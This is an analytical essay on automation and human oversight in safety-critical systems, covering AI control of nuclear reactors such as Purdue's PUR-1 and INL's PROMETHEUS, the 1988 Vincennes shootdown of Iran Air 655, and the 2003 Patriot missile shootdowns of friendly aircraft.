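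Steve Saunders, a communications analyst, wrote in Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* that four US reactors use AI in live operation. Two belong to Constellation Energy, which uses AI to predict maintenance needs, plan fuel use and monitor core temperatures. One of the others belongs to the utility PG&E and the other to Purdue University in Indiana.

Bad maintenance advice from a model can affect safety even if the model has no connection to a reactor's protection system. Salem's trip breakers stuck after years of neglect. A model that wrongly rated such a breaker as healthy could help to disable the protection system.

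### A reactor in Indiana, adjusted from Idaho

Purdue built its research reactor, PUR-1, in 1962 and converted it to digital control in 2019. As of May 2025, it was the only facility the NRC had licensed with fully digital safety and control systems, according to ANS's *Purdue’s research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025). In an earlier study there, a machine-learning model was used only to predict changes in a measure of how steadily the reactor was producing power. Purdue University's *Engineers develop faster, more accurate AI algorithm for improving nuclear reactor performance* reports 99% accuracy for the model.

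In July 2026 researchers changed the reactor's power from Idaho, according to INL's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). They linked computers in Idaho, Purdue's reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. At first an ordinary digital control loop calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move. The team then made the loop more autonomous by adding a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone at Purdue moving the rod by hand, and the reactor's safety system could overrule it throughout.

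PUR-1 is a real reactor, but its low power makes errors less dangerous. The experiment involved one auxiliary rod and steady operation, and it did not test whether the model could handle a failed pump.

Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, has presented a more elaborate design for "semi-autonomous" control:

1. Learned models identify what the reactor is doing, such as starting up, and flag sensor readings that don't fit.
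2. Written rules limit which control actions are available.
3. Another learned model predicts what each of those actions would lead to.
4. The software discards any action that would exceed a safety limit, scores the rest and picks the best.

The rule in the fourth step relies on the model's prediction in the third, so it will allow a dangerous action if the model wrongly predicts that the action will stay within the limits. The team has tested the system with noisy sensors and with false readings like those an attacker might inject.

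Simulations suggest that learned controllers could control reactor power well. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they kept a simulated microreactor (a very small reactor) closer to its target power than a conventional controller did when the sensors were noisy, and they moved the controls less. They had not yet been tested on hardware.

### PROMETHEUS

INL's director, John Wagner, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the laboratory's PROMETHEUS project would demonstrate an autonomous reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention". A month later, INL's *Idaho National Laboratory to accelerate nuclear energy deployment with NVIDIA AI* (2026) announced a partnership with the chipmaker and promised "human-in-the-loop workflows". Both descriptions could be true if people approve the designs but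 rarely touch the controls. Neither specifies which actions an operator would have to approve.

The partners planned to train models and run simulations on Energy Department supercomputers, and to evaluate NVIDIA machines on site for real-time operations. They planned to check the simulations against data from two small INL reactors, the 300-kilowatt research reactor NRAD and the microreactor MARVEL, which was not yet operating. In the announcement, they did not propose putting either reactor under AI control.

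In July 2026 the Energy Department selected the project to receive $60 million over three years, the largest of 278 awards in its programme, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). The project had 32 partners, including Westinghouse and Amazon.

By the autumn, INL's *Prometheus* page was describing a software platform. INL had built a prototype and aimed to deploy the full version by March 2027. The part called "Autonomous Operations" would monitor a plant, detect anomalies and recommend actions under human oversight. That is a much more modest role than the one in Wagner's testimony. (The page calls the technology "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use this term for AI, as NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.)

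### The case for fewer operators

Staffing adds far more to the cost of electricity from a small reactor than from a large one. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At an assumed $200,000 a year per person, the post costs $840,000 a year. A 1-megawatt reactor running all year produces 8,760 megawatt-hours, so the post adds about $96 to the cost of each. At a 1,000-megawatt plant, it adds about 10 cents. If one operator could watch ten of the small reactors, the added cost would fall below $10 per megawatt-hour.

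Developers therefore want to run many small reactors from one control centre, according to Purdue University. NRC staff added remote and autonomous operation to a work plan in July 2025 because developers had expressed interest. In May 2026 the agency proposed new rules, known as Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The NRC hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. Part 57 could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine.

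The NRC specifically asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. Part 57 was evidently still pending on 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a rule on reusing government test data as the first major reactor rule completed under that order.

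Developers also have a safety argument, because many microreactor designs rely on passive cooling, which needs no pumps or operator. The University of New Mexico's UNM-ISNPS (2026), for example, trained neural networks to control a simulated reactor cooled by the natural circulation of liquid sodium. If a reactor does reach a safe state by itself, the absence of an operator matters much less than it would have at Three Mile Island.

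Plans for larger savings have drawn more criticism. In a slide shown at an IAEA symposium in December 2025, Rian Bahran, the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, envisaged less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". Khlaaf told 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* that this showed "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop", and that it was unheard of in other safety-critical fields. Guerra, who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people could lose the know-how to respond. Bahran said in the same talk that humans would stay in the loop, but he was speaking about reactor design.

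The 5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. A plant where it refers to hours would be very different from one where it refers to decisions or staff numbers. Automatic control of steady processes is also old, and a low figure for normal operation is not necessarily dangerous in itself.

Guerra's point about know-how is the more serious. Operators get their practice during normal operation, so Bainbridge's warning about fading skills applies directly. Supervising a fleet adds another difficulty, because a grid failure or a bad software update could affect all ten reactors at once, leaving the operator a tenth of the time for each. Staffing plans that assume only one reactor has trouble at a time would have the same flaw as a calculation that treats Salem's two breakers as independent.

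### Why a learned controller is hard to license

An engineer can check a written shutdown rule by feeding in readings on either side of its limit. A neural network has no written rule to check this way. Its developers can state what they want it to do, but its behaviour depends on millions of numbers fitted during training, so evidence of how it will behave has to come largely from testing.

Testing alone takes a lot of tests. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which requires about

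n = 3 / p

tests without a single failure. The government study that Senator Biden cited after Salem put the rate of failed trips at about 1 in 28,000. Showing that a learned system was at least that reliable would take about 84,000 perfect tests.

The tests must also resemble the conditions the system will face. Real reactors produce plenty of data on normal operation but little on accidents, and Chatzidakis lists the shortage of abnormal data as a possible limit on such models. Engineers can simulate more accident data, but the model then learns the simulator's mistakes. A model trained on the simulator that the Three Mile Island crew had used would have been no better prepared for that accident than the crew were.

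Updates also make earlier test results much less useful, because a retrained controller may behave differently in situations where the old one passed. A company can freeze the model before testing, but the model then can't learn from operation. In a later opinion piece in Fierce Network, Saunders writes that the NRC is studying how to evaluate systems that keep adapting, while the Trump administration has proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by about 8% and eliminating nearly 200 jobs.

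The NRC has no separate licensing regime for AI and assesses each use under its existing rules. In 2023 it began a review of those rules and more than 500 regulatory guides, which explain how companies can comply. The results were published in October 2024. In the NRC's summary, the existing rules and guides are "generally sufficient", but some areas need clarification.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Southwest Research Institute found potential gaps in 71 guides. The largest group relied on people to carry out periodic tests and monitoring. Others gave too little guidance on judging calculations made with AI, or left it unclear whether operators should train only on the controls they still use and whether they should have a switch to take over from the AI. The guides on breathable air in control rooms might need rewriting if nobody is in the room. The institute also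 said that fail-safe design should detect inputs very unlike the training data, catch strange outputs and stop errors from spreading.

Existing requirements still apply to a plant that uses AI, so Saunders overstates the lack of AI-specific rules by treating it as a regulatory void. But most of these requirements require only that an action be completed, not that a person do it, so they protect the operator's role less than one might expect.

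### A learned controller inside fixed limits

The usual compromise is to let a learned model control the reactor but leave shutdown to a separate rule-based system that the model cannot change. The July experiment at Purdue worked this way. Chris Ritter, who heads AI work at INL, said that the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". The controller then doesn't need to pass 84,000 tests without a failure, because its mistakes should lead to a shutdown and some lost electricity.

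This is probably the best arrangement available, but it relies on trips being rare. If each of the 94 US commercial reactors needed one trip a year, and 1 trip in 28,000 failed, there would be a failure somewhere about once in 300 years. If erratic controllers raised the number to ten trips per reactor a year, there would be one about every 30 years. Operators and backup systems might still prevent an accident, but the extra trips would also wear out the breakers, as frequent use probably did at Salem.

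A trip system also protects only against the dangers its designers listed. A learned controller rewarded for steady power might withdraw too many control rods, as the operators at Chernobyl did. A written limit on withdrawal would prevent that if the designers know they need one. If the controller and the trip system share sensors, a faulty sensor could affect both.

The separation can also fail long before the reactor starts. PROMETHEUS is meant to generate, analyse and verify reactor designs as well as support reactor operation. Engineers set trip limits from a safety analysis. If one model's error affects both that analysis and the controller, the limit may be wrong in the same situation where the controller is wrong. Separate wiring would not prevent this common-cause failure. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) makes a similar point about Fukushima, where decisions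 made before construction about the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators contributed to the severity of the accident.

One remedy is to have a different team calculate the limits with different, physics-based software. NRC regulations already call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling, so a neural network could not simply replace that part of the analysis.

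## Iran Air Flight 655: a correct computer and a mistaken crew

Unlike a reactor, a warship that may be under attack has no safe state to fall back on. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off, but the crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

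Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. His report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs the flight from testimony and the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and many of the buttons operators pressed.

Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark by mistake in 1987, US commanders told their captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport with military and civilian traffic, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. That morning an Iranian gunboat fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship went after the gunboats, entered Iranian waters and opened fire at 9:43.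 It was still fighting them when the airliner took off four minutes later.

The table gives times three hours ahead of GMT and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Recorded distance | Recorded altitude | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet | The radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 9:48 | 44 miles | 2,500 feet | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft, and its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
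| 9:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | The Vincennes sends its first radio warning |
| 9:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14, and one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 9:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
| 9:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 9:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | The Sides sends the last warning on the civilian channel, and crew members start reporting a descent |
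| 9:54 | 12 miles | 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key at 9:54:05, and the first missile hits at 9:54:43 |

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gun battle. To aim its working gun, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

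### What Aegis did and what people did

Aegis is a rule-based system that combines a powerful radar with computers, displays and missiles. It can track several hundred aircraft at once, work out their course, speed and altitude, and exchange this information with other ships. It could not identify an aircraft's type, and the radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense report that identification was "still a matter for human judgment".

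Aegis can run at several levels of automation, although the details vary between versions. In manual operation, the crew carry out each step of an engagement. In semi-automatic operation, the computer prepares much of the engagement, but a person must authorise firing. In the most automatic mode, usually called Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets conditions the crew have set, unless someone stops it. The crew are then on the loop, as some US Patriot crews were in Iraq in 2003.

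On 3 July the crew were in the loop. Fogarty's report does not include the system's mode, but the recorded button presses show that several people had to act before a missile could launch. Rogers turned a key. Three seconds later the anti-air warfare coordinator, the officer in charge of the air-defence consoles, selected the missile, and eleven seconds after that another operator authorised firing.

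The crew had trouble with these steps. The coordinator had not finished qualifying for his post, and he kept pressing "engage" when the computer was prompting him to select a weapon. Because he had not completed the authorisation, another operator had to request a radar to guide the missiles more than 20 times before the system assigned one. These problems delayed the shot a little, but they had nothing to do with whether the target was an airliner. One weapon on the ship, a rapid-firing gun for last-ditch defence, was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on.

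### A code from the wrong aircraft

Military ships and aircraft use a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship sends a query, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 answered with Mode III code 6760 throughout, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

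The operator who identified aircraft used a separate display that showed replies from a chosen area. When he selected the airliner, that area was around Bandar Abbas. It did not move with the aircraft, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. During that time the display showed Mode II code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. The main Aegis computer, which matched replies to individual tracks, held only the airliner's correct code.

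The operator announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice channel, and a colleague put the label "F-14" on the large screens. The label stayed there even though the military code did not appear again. Several people also thought that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14, although the operator there denied doing so. The crew may therefore have believed that two sources agreed when they had only one mistaken reading.

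At 9:51 one officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. Nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

### A missed schedule and unanswered warnings

The crew had a timetable that listed Flight 655. The flight ran on Tuesdays and Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The task force had first sent this information to its ships only five days earlier. The flight was due to leave at 9:20 ship's time but left 27 minutes late. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history published by the US Navy's history office, a sailor checked the timetable and found no matching flight. Cox attributes this to the delay, the dark control room and confusion over time zones.

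A match with the flight schedule would have been useful but not conclusive, because an attacker could have chosen to take off at the scheduled time. The lack of a match was even weaker evidence, since airliners are often late.

The radio warnings have similar problems. Fogarty's timeline lists five on a military distress channel and four on the international civilian one, the last of which came from the Sides. (Cox counts ten warnings, and newspapers reported twelve.) Airliners don't normally carry radios that can receive the military channel. Three of the five warnings on that channel addressed an Iranian fighter or an F-14, so even an airline pilot who heard them would have had little reason to respond.

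The civilian warnings gave a course and speed but called the airliner only an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Fogarty judged them ambiguous. He also thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to the distress channel, because the pilot was busy climbing and talking to air traffic control. Calling the controllers directly would have been better, but the ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour.

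Silence is evidence of an attack only if attackers are more likely than airliners to stay silent. Before the Vincennes entered the Gulf, a task force briefing included a warning that on the military channel "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so silence on that channel was almost no evidence either way. Standing orders on self-defence also referred to cases where a captain was confident that the other side had received the warning, and nobody on board could have known that the aircraft had received theirs.

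Recent experience still gave the crew reason to suspect a fighter. In the previous month, US ships in the force had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week, and the ships had not needed to challenge most of them.

### Descending at 1,000 feet a mile

Flight 655 climbed continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Fogarty found that the altitudes Rogers received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 9:53:45. Then one operator, the tactical information coordinator, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers turned the key 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

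The operator's own console showed the altitude rising. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, wrote that the operator could not have been reading from it. The operator had been calling out updates whenever the voice channel was free because he was afraid the officers would forget about the aircraft during the gun battle, and towards the end he was shouting.

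Fogarty suggested that the operator might have confused distance with altitude, or called out only distances that others heard as altitudes. This fits well with the rate of descent Crist reports, 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would get by reading 11, 10 and 9 miles as 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. The operator later recalled that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. But mistaking distances for altitudes does not explain why others recalled altitudes of 6,000 to 8,000 feet.

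The officer who passed the report to Rogers had the true altitude on a console in front of him but didn't check it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with them before and thought them reliable. He trusted his colleagues over a machine that was right, so this was not automation bias.

Rogers had also changed the usual organisation, which made a check less likely. He moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to report to the task force by radio. That left the inexperienced coordinator in charge of the consoles. According to Fogarty, the information coordinator saw this inexperienced colleague as weak and became the informal leader, and the others accepted what the information coordinator said.

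### What happened to track 4474

Rogers later offered a different explanation, that the reports of a descent were accurate but described another aircraft. Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, drew on interviews with Rogers and tested his account against the published data.

Ships that share a radar picture need a common number for each aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. When the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, Aegis automatically matched the two tracks and adopted 4131 without alerting the operators. This freed 4474, which another US ship then happened to give to an A-6, a US Navy attack jet more than 100 miles away. The British ship HMS Manchester passed the A-6's track to the Vincennes.

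By Rogers's account, he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Someone typed the number into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner on the screen, and the console displayed the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The Department of Defense report supports some of this. Its timeline shows the track number changing at 9:48, and the Manchester using 4474 for a friendly jet at 9:51. At 9:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, and the data described an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two other operators later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, which fits the A-6 much better than the airliner, which was flying at about 380.

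Dotterway also compared 18 altitudes that the crew remembered with the recorded ones. Most of those from before 9:52 were within about 2,000 feet of the recorded altitude, but all seven from 9:54 were roughly 3,000 to 7,000 feet too low. Dotterway concluded that the crew had mixed up two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought.

The pattern is suggestive, but the comparison can't show where the wrong numbers came from. Crew members testified after hearing the reports of a descent and seeing the missiles hit. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after impact, when it was falling into the sea.

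The timing also fits poorly with Rogers's explanation. Aegis dropped the A-6's track 40 seconds after the operator called it up, probably before the false reports began at 9:53:45. The A-6 could have given the crew the idea of a descent, but it does not explain well why the reports continued. The information coordinator, who made most of them, remembered noticing the change to 4131 when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away.

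Fogarty wrote that tracks had not been mixed up, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This doesn't rule out the theory, which concerns 4474, but his report contains no evidence that anyone gave Rogers the A-6's data. The tapes can't show whether anyone did, because technicians could not recover what Rogers and the officers beside him had called up on their own displays. Cox nevertheless presents the exchange about 4474 as fact.

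Whatever Rogers heard, reusing an aircraft's number within minutes without telling anyone was bad design, because people under pressure naturally keep using the number they first learned.

### Stress or a bad display?

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. With their advice, he concluded that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The report calls one form of this distortion "scenario fulfillment". Once the information coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he unconsciously made the evidence fit. He expected a fighter that ignored warnings and kept approaching to be descending, so he perceived a descent.

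Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation of how a trained operator could report the opposite of what his console showed, but it is hard to test. The specialists already knew about the error they were explaining, and almost any misreading that agrees with a person's expectations could count as an example.

Critics attribute the crew's mistake to the design of the display. The Vincennes had four large screens for its senior officers, each 42 inches square. They could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude. Everyone could therefore see the mistaken label "F-14", but the altitude that might have cast doubt on it appeared only on individual consoles.

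Even there, altitude was listed with the track number, course, speed, bearing, distance and IFF codes. A single reading did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so an operator had to remember an earlier value and compare the two. Between 16 and 12 miles, Flight 655's altitude rose from 11,230 to 12,370 feet in about 40 seconds.

Crowe partly agreed with the critics. After visiting a mock-up of the control room with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, he wrote that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended looking at ways to show the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on those screens, and a way to make the IFF display follow the selected aircraft.

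The two explanations are compatible, because stress makes people more likely to see what they expect and a clear display makes them less likely to. Improving the display is a much more reliable remedy than trying to reduce stress during a gun battle. But it would not have helped the officer who passed on the false report, who had a correct number within reach and didn't look at it.

### The captain who thought it was no threat

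The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, decided it was not a threat. The Department of Defense report gives his reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to the Sides, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, it was emitting no military radar signals, and earlier flights had been harmless. He saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

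Two members of his crew remembered identifying the aircraft as a regular commercial flight and telling the officer in charge of the control room, who did not remember hearing this. Another described people in the control room yelling that it was an airliner.

The Sides had less advanced equipment, but its crew got the answer right with much the same evidence. They also had an easier task, because they weren't in a gun battle and the aircraft was heading for another ship. Carlson's first reason was about the safety of his own ship, so it would not have reassured Rogers.

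Cox writes that Carlson concluded the aircraft was an airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his. It did, but Carlson also assumed that a crew with better data would reach a better conclusion. A short radio message from him might have made Rogers look again. Rogers had taken tactical command of the Sides a few minutes earlier and could have asked for Carlson's opinion, but neither captain raised the subject.

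Cox also reports that some naval officers, including captains of other ships in the area, thought Rogers had created his own emergency by chasing the gunboats so aggressively. If the Vincennes had stayed away, the crew would have had more time and fewer reasons to connect an aircraft from Bandar Abbas with an attack.

### Would a fully automatic system have fired?

The official reviewers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if the computer had been his only source. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

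The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Carlucci agreed with Crowe. He said the errors were not crucial, blamed Iran for letting the airliner take off into a battle, and disciplined nobody. If he was right about the errors, a crew that read every display correctly would probably have shot down the airliner too. In that case, the main fault lay in the rules for deciding what counted as a threat.

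A fully automatic system would have depended on those rules even more. Suppose it had been programmed to fire at any "assumed enemy" aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles. Flight 655 met these conditions at 9:52, so the system would have fired about two minutes before Rogers did. If the rule had also required a Mode II code or a descent, the system would not have fired, because the computer had recorded neither.

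We can't tell from the settings in use that day which kind of rule the crew would have chosen. One automatic rule labelled unknown aircraft as assumed enemies, but only at speeds above 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's. Another was supposed to alert the crew to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 flew through that range, yet the tapes show that no aircraft set off an alert. The report doesn't explain why, but the rule probably had other conditions. The version the Pentagon released in 1988 left out all of the ship's automatic rules, and a fuller release still has gaps.

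It is also unclear whether any captain would have switched on automatic firing so close to a civilian airport. The computer's data were correct, but they didn't prove that the aircraft was an airliner. Iranian military aircraft had been seen using Mode III codes and following commercial routes, and a climbing aircraft can still attack.

The label that Crowe relied on came from a standing order to identify every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Such a broad rule is suitable for raising an alert but not for launching a missile. An automatic system that treated the label as grounds to fire would have shot down Flight 655 even if it had read all its data correctly. A month after the shootdown, Crist wrote that he would have the order corrected.

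## Patriot batteries in 2003: friendly aircraft shot down under human supervision

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft on combat missions, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The investigations that followed looked unusually closely at how people supervise an automatic weapon. Patriot can be set to fire unless somebody stops it, whereas on the Vincennes several people had to act before a missile could launch.

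### How Patriot classifies and engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and a set of launchers. Its computer follows each object the radar detects and, like Aegis, uses rules to classify the resulting track by its speed, its path and whether it answers an IFF query. An object that descends straight towards the battery without answering, for instance, may count as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters.

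The computer's classification of a target determines whether the crew may fire. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, Patriot was in Iraq to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, although batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly aircraft was therefore fairly safe from Patriot unless the computer classified it as a missile.

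In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares an engagement but an operator must authorise it (human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement (human "on the loop"). In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He argues that near-total automation suited Safeguard, but that Patriot operates lower down, where tracks are more ambiguous. Its automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the computer's decisions.

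When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army ended the war confident in the system and its automatic mode.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March GMT), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

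The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. It was actually a friendly aircraft, but it did not answer the IFF query, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The criteria for that symbol were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Such broad criteria might have been acceptable for alerting the crew, but the rules of engagement also made the classification grounds for firing.

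The Tornado's transponder had a fault. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for aircraft without a working IFF, but the aircrew had no reason to follow them.

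The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The missing transponder reply was weak evidence of an attack. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and if the transponder had failed on one in a thousand, about 41 friendly flights would have sent no reply. The missing reply was also one of the criteria for classifying the track as a missile, so it could not independently confirm that classification.

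The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The ministry's summary says about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery in a minute, but ten seconds would hardly have been enough to read the screen properly. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them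 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British summary says the crew launched the missile, so a person may well have approved the shot. Any such approval made little difference, because almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the machine.

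### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

Soon afterwards, a Patriot battery locked its radar on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders also wanted an additional check before Patriot engaged anything. Some units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This restored human control over firing, but it was confusing because the command that now authorised a launch sounded like a command to prepare for one.

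On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him as he was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In his last email home, he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

In Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

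Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In its summary, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

The accounts may differ over the order mostly in wording, since making a launcher ready was in effect an order to fire. Their disagreement over the track is harder to resolve. Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, which is closer to Central Command's version. His later explanation accounts better for how an aircraft could end up in the path of a missile fired at something much faster, but he presents part of it as his own belief. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

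Other crews saw false tracks. A reporter quoted in the AI Incident Database recalled that operators in a command post were staring at their screens when a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!"

Central Command's summary says that operators at all three sites became increasingly confident the missile was real when the second battery also reported it. But two batteries with the same radar and classification rules can make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker evidence than it seemed. A reactor's four trip channels have the same weakness if they share a faulty part.

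An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the director had done what the Army had trained him to do. Central Command announced no disciplinary action, though it found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Its summary gave no details.

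The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### Two launches out of eleven

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The often-quoted figure of 18% is the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft.

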